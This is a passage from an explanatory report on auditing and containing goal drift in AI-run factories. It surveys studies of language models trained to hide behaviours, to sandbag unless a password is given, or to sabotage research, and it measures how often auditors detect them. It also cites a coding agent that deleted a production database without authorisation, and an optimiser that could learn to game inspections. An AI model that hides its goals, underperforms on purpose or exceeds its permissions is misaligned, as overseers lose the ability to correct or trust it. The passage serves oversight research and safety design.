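*AuditBench* extends the test to 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. One behaviour is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and another is writing flawed reward functions. An AI investigator that could only converse with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs. This rose to 58 per cent with the best extra tool, which uses a helper program to write many varied openings for the model to continue. On the hardest group of models, the investigator's success rate averaged 22 per cent across all tools, and it did worse with most tools than with conversation alone.

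The investigator could make ten guesses per run, and one correct guess counted as success, which inflates the success rates compared with a real audit. But the investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger model might do better. *AuditBench* does not measure false alarms, because every model in the collection had a hidden behaviour.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested auditors on five models, two of which were sandbagging, meaning that they deliberately did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. A team of auditors spent 160 person-hours on the five models and classified only one correctly. It wrongly flagged all three normal models and missed one of the sandbagging ones. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, it classified two correctly. Training on a single correct answer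 was enough to restore a sandbagging model's full performance, but this sometimes improved normal models too, so it was more useful for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

| Test | Who looked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues: one hidden goal | Four human teams | Three teams found it |
| Anthropic: the same goal | AI investigator | 13% of single attempts, 42% with pooled findings |
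| Sheshadri and colleagues, *AuditBench*: 14 hidden behaviours | AI investigator | 35.5% by conversation, 58% with the best tool |
| Taylor and colleagues: two of five models underperform on purpose | Human team | Right about one model, then two |
| Treutlein and colleagues: three of five models sabotage openly | One person with an AI agent | Right about all five |
| Shenoy and colleagues: rigged research projects | People with AI help, then AI alone | 17% of sabotage methods fully identified, then up to 32% |

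Concealment seems to make auditing much harder, since the only perfect score came from models that did not hide what they were doing. An optimiser that drifts by accident would not have been trained to deny its behaviour, so it should be easier to audit than most of these models. But *AuditBench* warns that a planted behaviour may leave clearer traces inside a model than one that develops gradually, which would make real drift harder to find.

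Audit results also depend on how auditors set up their tools. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used one AI model to test others for cheating on programming tasks, with scores from 1 to 10. Giving the auditing model a sample of real software to draw on lowered the average score in one pairing from 4.8 to 1.3. Giving it records from a related test raised the score in another pairing from 1.7 to 6.1. The model under audit did not change in either case. A plant's score from this kind of audit would mean little unless the auditor used the same set-up every time.

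False alarms also become a serious problem when real cases are rare. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if 1 per cent of projects were rigged, only about 1.6 per cent of the projects their auditors flagged would be rigged. A company that shut down a production line after every warning would soon stop commissioning audits, because almost all of the shutdowns would be unnecessary.

### The cars that recognised the test

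Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-known industrial example of a control system that behaved differently under test. From the 2009 model year, the company sold diesel cars in the United States with engine software that detected official emissions tests. These tests take place on rollers in a laboratory, where a car follows a fixed pattern of speeds and nobody turns the steering wheel. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, the software monitored the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. It switched the emissions controls fully on when these readings matched a test, and reduced the controls' effectiveness on the road.

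People at the company designed this deliberately, so it was fraud rather than goal drift. The case is still relevant to audits of self-optimising plants because an optimiser could arrive at the same behaviour without anyone intending it. If passing inspections raised its score and inspection days looked different from other days, the optimiser could learn to schedule upkeep just before the inspector came.

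The discovery came from road tests commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group. Engineers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and measured their exhaust on ordinary roads. Two of the cars, a Volkswagen Jetta and a Volkswagen Passat, had passed in the laboratory, but in the road results, published in May 2014, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

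The measurements showed that something was wrong, but not why. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled nearly half a million cars for a software update, which California's regulators found did too little. In September 2015, after the regulators refused to approve its 2016 models, the company admitted that it had installed software to cheat emissions tests. The Environmental Protection Agency said the cars' emissions were up to 40 times the limit, and Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide were affected. The admission came sixteen months after the measurements were published, although the evidence was physical and anyone with the equipment could repeat the tests.

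### What a factory auditor can measure

The engineers in West Virginia never had to read the engine software, which suggests that factories may be easier to audit than chatbots. Nobody has an instrument that shows whether a chatbot's advice served the user. But a battery-cell line turns materials and electricity into cells, which an auditor can buy from a shop and charge and discharge hundreds of times. The auditor can also cut some open. The electricity supplier's meter shows how much power the plant used, even if the optimiser has altered the meters inside. The paste delivered should also roughly equal the paste in the finished cells, the scrap and the stock, so any large gap needs an explanation.

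The auditor can also choose what to measure after the optimiser has made its decisions. An optimiser that has learned to produce good readings on the plant's own instruments has had no chance to learn to do the same on the auditor's. This advantage fades if the auditor takes the same measurements every year and the owners add the results to the optimiser's score, because the measurements then become another proxy.

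Many factory optimisers are also simpler than the language models in the hidden-goal tests. Liu and Yang's stroke programs are closer to these optimisers, since they take a short list of numbers and return one number. The researchers planted one flaw in each of 24 copies, for example by reversing the effect of a known risk factor. GPT-6 Astra, using only queries, found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs and ranked it as the top problem in 68 of those. A typical run took 16 minutes. An auditor could test a scheduler in the same way, by submitting thousands of imaginary weeks and checking whether a worn roller ever gets replaced.

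That result is limited to large flaws and to instructions that named the kinds of problem to look for. A simple script written with those kinds in mind found all 24. GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems, and 60 per cent of the reports that could be checked failed the check, mostly because the effect was real but too small to count. It reported problems in most of the flawless programs too. Liu and Yang suggest having a program check each report before a person reads it, which would be straightforward for a scheduler that the auditor can query freely.

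For a single plant with a numerical optimiser, an audit is much more likely to succeed than the language-model results suggest, as long as the auditor has a copy of the optimiser to query and can measure the products independently. Poor upkeep is still hard to detect, because a cell made on a worn roller may pass every test for years, and the auditor has to think of measuring the roller itself. Even if the roller is badly worn, the auditor can't tell from the measurement whether the goal changed, a forecast was wrong or parts arrived late. To find out, the auditor needs the record of changes and the approved version to compare with the current one.

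The advantage also shrinks for decisions made higher up in the company. When a language-model agent sets order volumes or priorities, no instrument can measure its decisions directly, and the agent can explain each one fluently. In Critch and Russell's production web scenario, auditors could weigh and count the goods but had no legible record of why the companies were making them.

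## Design principles and rules meant to keep goals fixed

An audit can find drift only after it has begun. Engineers and lawmakers have also tried to prevent drift, or to limit the harm it can do before anyone notices. Some proposals protect the written objective. Others physically limit the machines, require long runs to stop for an outside check, or place duties on whoever builds the equipment.

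### Wei's self-governing factory

The most ambitious design is the AI Autonomous Governance Factory, which Wei sets out in the preprint that proposes moving people above the loop. Wei considers factories easier to govern than general-purpose AI because their aims are measurable, fences and emergency stops can physically enforce limits, and the product soon shows whether a decision was right. A badly coated foil does show up within hours, although the effects of neglecting a roller may take years to appear.

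The design governs objectives, rules, boundaries and risks separately. For objectives, the AI monitors indicators such as yield, energy use and the time each product takes. When an indicator misses its target, the AI looks for the cause and tests a correction on a digital twin. This would help against behavioural drift that lowers an indicator, for example when a retrained model reduces the yield. It would do little about proxy gaming, which keeps the indicators high.

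The rules are entries in a database that software can read. Each has four parts: a trigger, a type of constraint, the thing it constrains, and a priority. Wei's example is a reflow oven, which melts solder to attach components to circuit boards:

- Trigger: the measured temperature in a heating zone is above the safety limit.
- Constraint: no further heating.
- Object: the temperature control module.
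- Priority: safety.

A rule engine checks every decision the AI proposes and blocks those that break a rule. Safety ranks above quality, quality above efficiency, and efficiency above cost, so an instruction to work faster or save energy can never override the oven rule. With weights, by contrast, a large enough gain in one quantity can always make up for a loss in another. The rules are stored outside the AI's reasoning software so that engineers can upgrade that software without changing the rules.

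This part of the design bears most directly on objective rewriting. The owners of the battery-cell line could write a rule that rejects any schedule with less than two hours of upkeep a day, and give it the same rank as quality. The machines would then get their two hours even if the optimiser lowered its weight on upkeep to zero. However, the rule only requires a certain amount of time, so the optimiser could still fill the two hours with five-minute cleanings.

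Boundaries determine who may decide what. The AI schedules daily work alone, equipment design changes must first pass a simulation, and major decisions such as a safety shutdown trigger a human review. Wei does not specify whether the shutdown must wait for the review, which would be very important in a building with no people in it. A log records every decision and the reasons for it.

To govern risks, the AI combines the health of the equipment, the stock of materials and fluctuations in quality into one index. There are three alert levels:

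- Yellow: the factory takes more samples and runs more simulations.
- Orange: production slows to 70 per cent, and the factory starts making replacement parts.
- Red: some stations stop, and robots move the workpieces already loaded to a buffer area.

Long neglect of upkeep should eventually raise this index, provided that some instrument measures the parts that are wearing out.

Wei's factory would also build much of its own equipment, with one production line making specialised machines for another. Wei warns that a faulty machine would pass from one line to the next without any outside supplier checking it. Wei therefore proposes an "independent audit loop", in which outside evaluators regularly check the quality of the equipment the factory makes. Like the human review of major decisions, this adds a judgement that the AI does not control.

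Engineers would withdraw in stages, each with a milestone.

| Stage | Division of work | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Engineers feed their designs, specifications and control programs into the AI's training data | The AI writes correct control programs for at least 80% of standard production scenarios |
| 2 | The AI proposes, and engineers review each proposal | Engineers approve more than 85% of proposals directly, and no AI design fault causes an accident for three months |
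| 3 | The AI leads, and engineers deliberately intervene less | Engineers intervene in under 5% of cases and reject under 15% of decisions |
| 4 | The AI runs the production system alone | Six months from prototype to mass production without intervention, with results at least as good as the best human-run plants |

Wei has not tested any of this and extrapolates the thresholds from laboratory results and comparable projects. The table follows Wei's account of the stages, which puts the six months without intervention in stage 4, but another passage of the preprint puts them in stage 3. This needs settling before anyone tries the scheme, because in stage 3 the test would decide whether people may leave, while in stage 4 it would begin after they had handed over full authority. The approval milestones are also easy to pass for the wrong reason, since reviewers who stop checking approve nearly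 everything.

### The independent safety layer

Wei's rule engine is software within the factory's own AI system, whereas process engineers have long preferred to put their most important limits in separate equipment. Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission describe how to do this. IEC 61508 covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies the approach to process plants such as refineries and chemical works.

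A safety function under these standards has a sensor, a logic unit and a final element, such as a valve or a power switch. Together they must be independent enough of the ordinary controls that a fault in those controls cannot disable them. The coating oven on the battery-cell line gives a good example, if its paste contains a flammable solvent. The oven drives the solvent off as vapour, and a fan keeps the vapour thin enough that it cannot ignite. An intervention might go as follows:

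1. The optimiser slows the fan a little each week, because this saves electricity.
2. The vapour in the oven becomes more concentrated. A dedicated sensor measures it, and the optimiser has no means of recalibrating that sensor.
3. The concentration reaches 40 per cent of the lowest level that can ignite. The logic unit trips at this fixed limit, whatever the production plan or the optimiser's forecast.
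4. The logic unit cuts the power to the heaters, stops the foil and the paste, and runs the fan at full speed through its own wiring.
5. The line stays down until a person has found the cause and reset the system by hand.

The layer would act the same way whichever form of drift had slowed the fan. The optimiser might have reduced a weight on safety, its score might count electricity but not vapour, or a retrained model might underestimate how much solvent the paste gives off. The layer contains the effect without removing the cause, so after the reset the optimiser will start slowing the fan again unless somebody changes its objective or limits.

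The software layer in the air-conditioning experiment checked an AI agent's commands, whereas the vapour sensor measures the state of the plant. Commands that are each acceptable can together make an oven dangerous, and only a measurement of the oven will detect the danger.

The standards grade safety functions by how often they may fail when needed. For functions that have to act no more than once a year, the lowest of the four grades allows a failure in between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 cases, and each further grade is ten times stricter. A common approximation for a simple, single-channel function is

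probability of failure when needed ≈ λT / 2

Here λ is the yearly rate of dangerous faults that stay hidden until somebody tests the equipment, and T is the number of years between tests. With a rate of 0.01 and a test every year, the result is 0.005, or 1 in 200, which meets the second grade. With a test only every four years, the result rises to 0.02, or 1 in 50, and the function falls to the lowest grade.

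Testing the safety layer takes machine time, so an optimiser that schedules all maintenance could postpone the tests and weaken the layer without changing it directly. The owners therefore have to keep the test schedule out of the optimiser's control too.

Drift can also force the layer to act more often. If the vapour reaches the limit once in ten years and the layer fails 1 time in 200, an unprotected event should happen about once in 2,000 years. If a drifting optimiser brings the vapour to the limit every year, the interval shrinks to 200 years. An owner who counts the trips gets an early warning from equipment that the optimiser doesn't control.

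These standards are cautious about putting learning software in the safety layer itself. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults in safety software at the three stricter grades. The layer is valuable because it is simple enough for people to check completely.

### Simplex: a simple controller in reserve

Shutting down a production line is expensive, and some systems, such as an aircraft in flight, cannot be shut down at all. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture, which lets a system keep running when its most advanced software malfunctions. A complex controller normally runs the system, with a simple controller as backup. The simple controller performs less well, but engineers have verified it thoroughly. A small decision module checks the state of the system and switches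 to the simple controller when necessary.

The difficult part is deciding when to switch to the simple reserve controller, because even a perfect one cannot prevent an accident if the switch comes too late. Engineers therefore work out the recoverable region, the set of states from which the reserve controller can still keep the system within its limits. The module must switch before the next step could take the system outside that region.

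Suppose the oven on the battery-cell line must never go above 160 °C. After the simple controller cuts the heating, stored heat can raise the temperature by another 6 degrees. The complex controller could raise it by at most 2 degrees between two readings by the decision module. The module then has to switch to the simple controller at 160 − 6 − 2 = 152 °C. If it waited until 160 °C, the oven could reach 168 °C.

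This design appeals to operators of self-optimising plants because the complex controller can be anything, including a neural network that nobody understands. The guarantee depends on the simple controller, the decision module and the measurements they use. Google's cooling system has a related arrangement that returns control to conventional rules if something goes wrong with the AI.

The idea could also work for production planning. The simple controller would be a fixed timetable with three hours each for output, energy saving and upkeep. The module would switch to it when the machines were close to wearing out faster than its upkeep hours could repair them. This would limit the damage from both objective rewriting and behavioural drift. However, someone would first have to work out how much neglect those hours could make up for, which is much harder for a whole line than for an oven.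 An optimiser that stayed just inside the boundary could also drift without ever triggering the switch.

### Checkpoints and who may change the goal

Safety layers and reserve controllers protect quantities for which engineers can specify a limit. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead examines what information a person or a monitor would need to judge whether a system still serves its authorised goal, and whether the system's own records can supply it.

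A system's records sometimes cannot show whether its goal has drifted. Li and colleagues use the example of a bibliography entry that lists authors, title, journal and year. The entry looks the same whether or not the cited work exists, so only a search of the literature can show whether it does. Their general result is that if two runs of a system leave the same record, but the goal has drifted in only one, no monitor that reads only the record can judge both correctly. Adding monitors does not help if they all read only that record.

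The same could happen on the battery-cell line. Suppose two lines have identical logs showing healthy rollers, but on one of them the vibration sensor has come loose and gives a healthy reading whatever the roller's condition. Software that reads only the logs must rate both lines the same. A technician with a separate gauge could tell them apart immediately.

Li and colleagues use the term "anchor" for the point where such outside information or judgement enters. A checkpoint is an anchor placed within a run. Other anchors come earlier, for example when people approve the specification that an automatic checker will use.

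A second result shows why approving a system before it starts is not enough. Li and colleagues describe a system that simulates another program and switches to a new goal if that program ever finishes. Predicting whether the system will keep its goal requires knowing whether the program finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine this for every program. So no general test can certify in advance, for every possible system, that it will keep its goal for ever. The theorem does not rule out proofs about a particular system or a limited period, and such a proof might well be possible for a simple scheduler with fixed weights. Where no proof is possible, checking has to continue while the system runs.

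Li and colleagues hold that only the principal, the person or institution with the right to set a goal, may revise it. Anyone, including an AI system, may supply information that clarifies what the principal meant, and an AI may analyse options and recommend a new goal. Once the principal authorises a new goal, it becomes the reference against which people measure any later drift.

A legal case illustrates why somebody has to hold this authority. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that a discount could be claimed after the trip, contrary to the airline's policy. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Li and colleagues conclude that an institution must answer for any standard its systems state, and must therefore specify who may set and revise that standard.

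They sort tasks into five tiers, each with its own place for an outside check. A single system can have tasks in several tiers, as the battery-cell line would.

| Kind of task | Where the outside check belongs | Example on the battery-cell line |
|---|---|---|
| Software can check every result | In the specification, before the run | Coating settings within a permitted range |
| Checkers can examine only samples | In the design of regular audits | Quality of finished cells |
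| Long chains of steps, some irreversible | At spaced checkpoints and before irreversible steps | A year of production schedules |
| Setting the goal itself | With the owners, who may take advice from AI | The weights on output, energy saving and upkeep |
| Decisions for which rules require an answerable person | At that person's signature | Restarting the line after a change to its safety equipment |

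A signature works as a check only if the signer has the evidence and time to judge the process and the power to stop it. A case from 2025 shows why checks should come before irreversible steps. Replit's coding agent deleted a production database without authorisation during a freeze on changes, and a checkpoint afterwards could only have recorded the loss.

### How far apart the checkpoints should be

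Li and colleagues also calculate how long a system may run between checkpoints. They divide its work into steps and suppose that each step is correct with a probability of at least p, given that all the steps before it were correct. A stretch of L steps is then entirely correct with a probability of at least pᴸ. If the owners want this to be at least some target τ, the longest permissible stretch is

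L* = ln τ / ln p, rounded down

With the illustrative values p = 0.95 and τ = 0.5, the formula gives 13.5, so a checkpoint must come after at most 13 steps. The guaranteed minimum probability that every step is correct is 51 per cent for 13 steps and 49 per cent for 14. If each step were a weekly schedule on the battery-cell line, the owners would need a checkpoint every quarter.

The answer depends heavily on both values. If the owners wanted a 90 per cent chance of an error-free stretch, they would have to check every two weeks. If each schedule were 99 per cent reliable, they could leave 68 weeks between checkpoints with a target of 50 per cent.

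Checkpoints can fail too. Suppose that a checkpoint finds and corrects an existing error with a probability of at least q, and never spoils work that was correct. Over n steps there are k checkpoints, including one at the end. The chance that at least one of them leaves an error in place is at most

1 − [pᴸ + (1 − pᴸ) × q]ᵏ

For 100 steps with a checkpoint every 13 steps, k is 8. With q = 0.99, each checkpoint leaves the work correct with a probability of at least 0.513 + 0.487 × 0.99, or about 0.995. The chance of at least one failure across all eight checkpoints is at most 3.83 per cent.

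Li and colleagues also calculate that, with a single check after all 100 steps, the chance that the work is still wrong after the check is at most 0.994 per cent. This limit is lower than the one for eight checkpoints because the two measure different events. The limit for eight checkpoints counts every checkpoint that leaves an error, even if a later one repairs it, while the limit for a single check counts only errors that remain at the end. Li and colleagues warn that these limits cannot show which schedule works better.

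The calculation for a single final check also depends on the generous assumption that the check can correct 99 per cent of the runs that contain errors. The chance that all 100 steps are correct could be as low as 0.6 per cent, so almost every run might reach the check with an error. The assumption may be reasonable for a document, but a final check cannot undo physical damage, such as a bearing that failed a year earlier because it was not greased.

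In a real plant, engineers would have to measure both p and q, and the result depends on what they count as a correct step. They need to compare each schedule with the division the owners authorised, just as a control chart needs a fixed baseline. A checkpoint that makes this comparison can reveal any of the three forms of drift, as long as the people there bring their own measurements of whatever the proxies leave out.

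### Assured autonomy

Operations researchers, who use mathematics to plan activities such as deliveries and production, propose building the limits into the decision process. In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) start from what they call the autonomy paradox: the more freedom a system has to act, the more formal structure it needs. They write mainly about generative AI, which produces plausible plans that may exceed a machine's capacity or a warehouse's stock.

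Dai and colleagues argue that neither an instruction in a prompt nor a penalty in a score is an enforceable constraint. For partly autonomous systems they recommend "propose-then-certify", in which the AI proposes a plan and a conventional optimisation program checks it against hard constraints. If the plan breaks a constraint, the program changes it into a permitted one or rejects it. The system logs each repair, and frequent repairs count as a warning. On the battery-cell line, if the program had to add more upkeep back into the planner's schedules every month, the repair log would show that the planner's priorities were changing, even though every schedule that reached the machines was acceptable.

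The response to warnings should also follow a plan. Dai and colleagues link each signal to an action and someone responsible. When a signal crosses a fixed threshold, the system loses some of its permitted actions. If the problem persists, the system returns to a conservative policy, much as in Simplex. If the risk stays high, a person has to authorise further commitments. Designers must set the thresholds by weighing missed problems against false alarms, delay and reviewers' workload.

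For risks that the data barely show, Dai and colleagues recommend planning against an imagined opponent:

minimise over plans θ the maximum over P of E_P[C(θ, x)]

Here x stands for the conditions the plant may meet, C is the cost of plan θ under those conditions, and E_P is the average cost when conditions follow the probabilities P. The opponent may choose the worst P from a range the designers consider plausible. The planner then picks the plan that does best against that choice.

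This could protect the battery-cell line from its drifting wear model. Suppose a plan with one hour of upkeep costs 10 when parts wear normally and 40 when they wear fast, while a plan with three hours costs 12 and 15. If the chance of fast wear is 5 per cent, as the wear model estimates, the one-hour plan costs 11.5 on average and the three-hour plan 12.15, so an ordinary optimiser would choose one hour. If the designers consider any chance up to 20 per cent believable, the worst-case averages are 16 and 12.6, so an optimiser that minimises the worst-case average would choose three hours.

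As retraining on quiet records lowers the model's estimate from 5 per cent towards zero, an ordinary optimiser favours the one-hour plan more strongly. The robust plan stays the same, as long as the designers set the range themselves and don't let the model update it. This protects against behavioural drift, but not against proxy gaming if the cost C omits something the owners care about.

Dai and colleagues also favour generative models that produce their output by a deterministic process after one random draw. An auditor can feed in the same starting point and replay exactly how a plan was produced. They acknowledge that this makes a system easier to inspect but doesn't make it safe, and that a deterministic system with a wrong rule may spread the error faster.

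The paper describes the remaining human task in a fully autonomous plant as "constitutional". People decide which actions are admissible, what the objectives are, which constraints nobody may break, what each program may know, and how conflicts between programs are resolved. The paper compares this to the rules of an electricity grid, where engineers once recommended individual adjustments and now write the code that automatic controllers must obey. It is a conceptual design and research agenda, so it does not measure how well the whole arrangement would work in a factory.

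### What European law says about machines that change themselves

Manufacturers have largely been free to choose which of these precautions against self-modification to adopt. From 20 January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will require some of them. It replaces a 2006 directive and covers machinery with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A group of machines that work together as a whole also counts as machinery, so the battery-cell line could be regulated as a single machine.

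Several of its requirements correspond closely to the engineering principles above.

| Requirement | Consequence on the battery-cell line |
|---|---|
| The machine may not change its own settings or rules where this could cause a hazard, even while learning | The optimiser may not raise the vapour limit |
| A self-evolving machine may not act beyond its defined task and movement space | A robot that loads foil may not take up another job elsewhere |
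| The machine must collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration | An unauthorised change leaves a trace |
| The control system must be able to log interventions and versions of safety software, for five years after each upload | Inspectors can see which version was running |
| Software-based safety systems in self-evolving machines must be able to record their safety decisions, and keep the data for a year | Inspectors can reconstruct a recent trip |
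| People must be able to correct a self-evolving machine at all times to keep it safe | The owners cannot install an optimiser that locks them out |

The European Union also requires manufacturers to assess in advance the hazards that could arise from a machine's intended evolution. The European Parliament's official summary, *Regulation on machinery products*, lists self-evolving components and systems that use machine learning for safety functions among the six categories that a third party, rather than the manufacturer, must assess.

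The regulation has a stricter supervision rule for driverless vehicles than for production-planning software. Where an autonomous mobile machine needs a supervisory function, a person must be able to receive its alerts from a distance and stop it, restart it or move it to safety. The machine must not be able to operate if that function is inactive. A cart that carries foil around the battery-cell line may therefore need a person to supervise it remotely, but the regulation has no such rule for the software that decides how much foil the line should coat.

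This difference follows from the law's purpose, which is to protect health and safety and, where appropriate, animals, property and the environment. The rule against self-made changes is the closest these requirements come to banning a system from rewriting its own objective, and it applies only where the change could lead to a hazard. An optimiser that lowered its own weight on upkeep would break the rule if a worn roller could injure someone. If the only result were poor cells and an early repair bill, the rule would not apply and the owners would have to deal with the matter themselves. The logs also have a narrow purpose, since manufacturers must provide them so that a national authority can check compliance on request. An auditor working for the owners would need a separate arrangement.

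An update can bring a machine under renewed scrutiny if it is a "substantial modification", meaning a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, that creates a hazard or increases a risk, and that requires certain kinds of new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties. A learning system's ordinary adjustments will usually fall outside this definition because the manufacturer planned for it to learn. Fifty small changes to a weight, each within the permitted step, would probably not count, even if nobody would have expected their total.

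### The AI Act after its 2026 amendments

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has more detailed rules for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Three of them bear on goal drift:

- Logs. The system must record events automatically throughout its lifetime, and its provider must keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
- Oversight. People must be able to oversee the system effectively during use. As Li and colleagues summarise Article 14, the measures should be proportionate to the risks, the level of autonomy and the context, and the overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations and stop it.
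- Substantial modification. A change that the provider did not foresee in the original assessment, and that affects compliance or the system's intended purpose, requires a new assessment. For a system that keeps learning, changes that the provider described and had assessed at the start do not count.

The Act also requires providers of learning systems to reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later operation. The wear model on the battery-cell line has much the same problem, since its own maintenance decisions shape the records it learns from.

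For factories, however, the law changed in July 2026. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The stated reason for the change is that the Act and the Machinery Regulation might overlap. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, published by KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, reports that the amendment came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time.

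The requirements are due to return through the Machinery Regulation. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, a guide that reproduces the new provisions, describes the protection as relocated. The European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules on logs, human oversight, risk management, quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The list omits the Act's rule on reassessment after a substantial modification, so the Machinery Regulation's own definition of substantial modification will matter more for machines that learn.

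The Omnibus also narrowed the range of systems that count as high-risk. Part of the test is whether an AI system is a "safety component", and the European Union now explains that a system intended solely for "performance optimisation" does not perform a safety function. The optimiser on the battery-cell line, whose job is to save money, fits that description. But the definition also includes any component whose failure or malfunction endangers people or property, so the owners would still have to consider what could happen if the optimiser went wrong. If a bad schedule could cause a fire, the optimiser may be a safety component.

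The Act still applies directly to some industrial AI outside machinery, including safety components in the supply of electricity, gas and water. The Omnibus postponed the main obligations for these systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems of a type already on the market before that date do not have to meet the new requirements unless their design changes significantly, in which case the Act applies in full. A system that retrains itself every night could lose this exemption if regulators treat retraining as a significant design change.

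### Official advice for plant operators

Governments have also published advice without legal force. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* on 3 December 2025, after writing it with eight other agencies. The nine agencies come from seven countries. Operational technology means the hardware and software that control physical equipment. The guidance is for companies that run critical infrastructure such as water and power, though most of it would suit any automated plant.

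CISA asks operators to follow four principles: understand the risks of AI and train their staff, examine whether a particular use is justified, set up governance and continuous testing, and build in oversight and failsafe mechanisms. It shares Bainbridge's concern about fading manual skills. It also notes that regulators may require operators to produce an audit trail of the AI's decisions, which may be difficult.

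The guidance assigns different kinds of AI to different layers of a plant. Near the machines, it mostly describes models that make predictions, detect anomalies or help keep equipment in a known safe state. In the layer above the supervisory controls, models forecast maintenance needs and advise operators. Large language models typically belong in the business layers, where they may work on data exported from the plant. This arrangement would keep language-model agents from directly controlling equipment, but it would put them in the layers where a company sets the plant's priorities.

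CISA's guidance lists model drift among the main risks, but the term is narrower than goal drift. It means that an AI model becomes less accurate because it receives data unlike its training data, for example after a change in the production process. Continuous testing against real breakdowns would catch this loss of accuracy in the battery-cell line's wear model, but not an optimiser that predicts wear perfectly and still schedules too little maintenance.

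## Whether containment is enough: objections and replies

A plant that follows all of this advice could still drift. A fixed limit helps only if somebody foresaw the harm, an alarm helps only if its threshold stays where the owners set it, and an audit helps only if the auditor knows what to look for. Competition gives owners reasons to spend less on all three, and several authors have proved that no general safety test can exist. Some of these objections are much stronger than others, and some that would be serious for a whole industry matter much less for a numerical optimiser on one battery-cell line.

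### Harm inside the limits

Engineers usually write a safety limit to prevent an accident they have imagined. A coating oven, for example, has a vapour limit because someone foresaw an explosion, but that limit does nothing about accidents nobody foresaw. An optimiser that searches thousands of plans may well find a harmful one that stays within every limit.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, make a similar argument using the law of requisite variety, from W. Ross Ashby's 1956 work on cybernetics. Under this law, a system can keep to its goal only if its responses are varied enough to counter whatever its surroundings do. By this reasoning, having the right response to a few expected situations is not control, because an unexpected problem can still push the system off its goal.

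Owners can reply by limiting physical quantities instead of listing accidents. This approach suits a factory because, as Wei argues, a factory can enforce limits physically. The kinetic energy of a robot arm is ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed. A 200-kilogram arm moving at 2 metres per second carries 400 joules. If its drive cannot exceed 0.25 metres per second while a technician is nearby, it carries at most about 6 joules, whatever made it move. Likewise, if the building never holds more than one day's supply of solvent, a fire can burn at most that amount of solvent, however it starts.

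These caps on energy, materials and movement work well against sudden accidents but do nothing about neglect. A roller can wear out without the plant exceeding any of them. Only a required minimum, such as two hours of upkeep a day, covers an omission, and somebody has to foresee the omission to write the rule.

The product can also cause harm after it leaves the factory. A line that makes 100,000 battery cells a day could ship three million in a month before anyone noticed a fault. The owners could limit this by holding each batch until an outside laboratory has tested a sample. A week's wait would mean storing 700,000 cells, which costs money and creates a fire risk. The tests would also miss a fault that takes two years to appear.

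Caps can backfire as well. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. Their example is a heating system that could cope with severe cold but fails because someone configured it never to run at full power. On the battery-cell line, a cap on the building's total electricity could leave the oven fan short of power just when the vapour was rising. The safety equipment therefore needs a separate supply that the cap does not cover.

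### A governor inside the system it governs

In Wei's self-governing factory, the AI corrects its own performance within boundaries that people set, but it also runs many of the systems that would show whether it was staying within those boundaries.

The alert thresholds are a good example. Wei suggests setting them from industrial standards and the factory's operating history, with Bayesian updating while the factory runs. A Bayesian estimate starts from an assumption and gives the data more weight as they accumulate. If the standards count for as much as 100 days of readings, then after three years of daily readings the factory's records outweigh them by about eleven to one. If the factory neglected upkeep throughout those years, the threshold now marks what is unusual for a neglected factory. Wei does not specify how much weight the records should get, so a careful engineer could limit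 it.

Engineers who have stopped checking could also meet Wei's milestone of intervening in fewer than 5 per cent of cases. If engineers never intervene needlessly,

intervention rate = share of decisions that are bad × share of bad decisions the engineers catch

A factory where 4 per cent of decisions are bad and the engineers catch them all has the same intervention rate, 4 per cent, as one where 20 per cent are bad and the engineers catch one in five. Both factories pass the milestone. The second case becomes more likely the longer engineers work with a system that seems reliable, because they become complacent.

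The remedy is to store the thresholds where the optimiser has no permission to write, and to let only the owners change them, at checkpoints. The owners can also measure how well the engineers check by slipping known bad schedules into the review queue and blocking them from reaching the machines. If the engineers reject only 20 of 100 planted schedules, they are probably catching about a fifth of the bad ones, so an intervention rate of 4 per cent suggests that about 20 per cent of real decisions are bad. The planted schedules would have to resemble slow drift, because engineers who catch obvious errors may still miss a few minutes of lost upkeep.

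This is a strong answer to objective rewriting, since an optimiser cannot change a file it has no access to. It is weaker when the people who hold the authority decide how to use it by relying on the system's own summaries. They may also have reasons to loosen the limits. An orange alert slows Wei's factory down, so a manager with a delivery to meet would be tempted to raise the alert threshold.

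### Who will still know how to check

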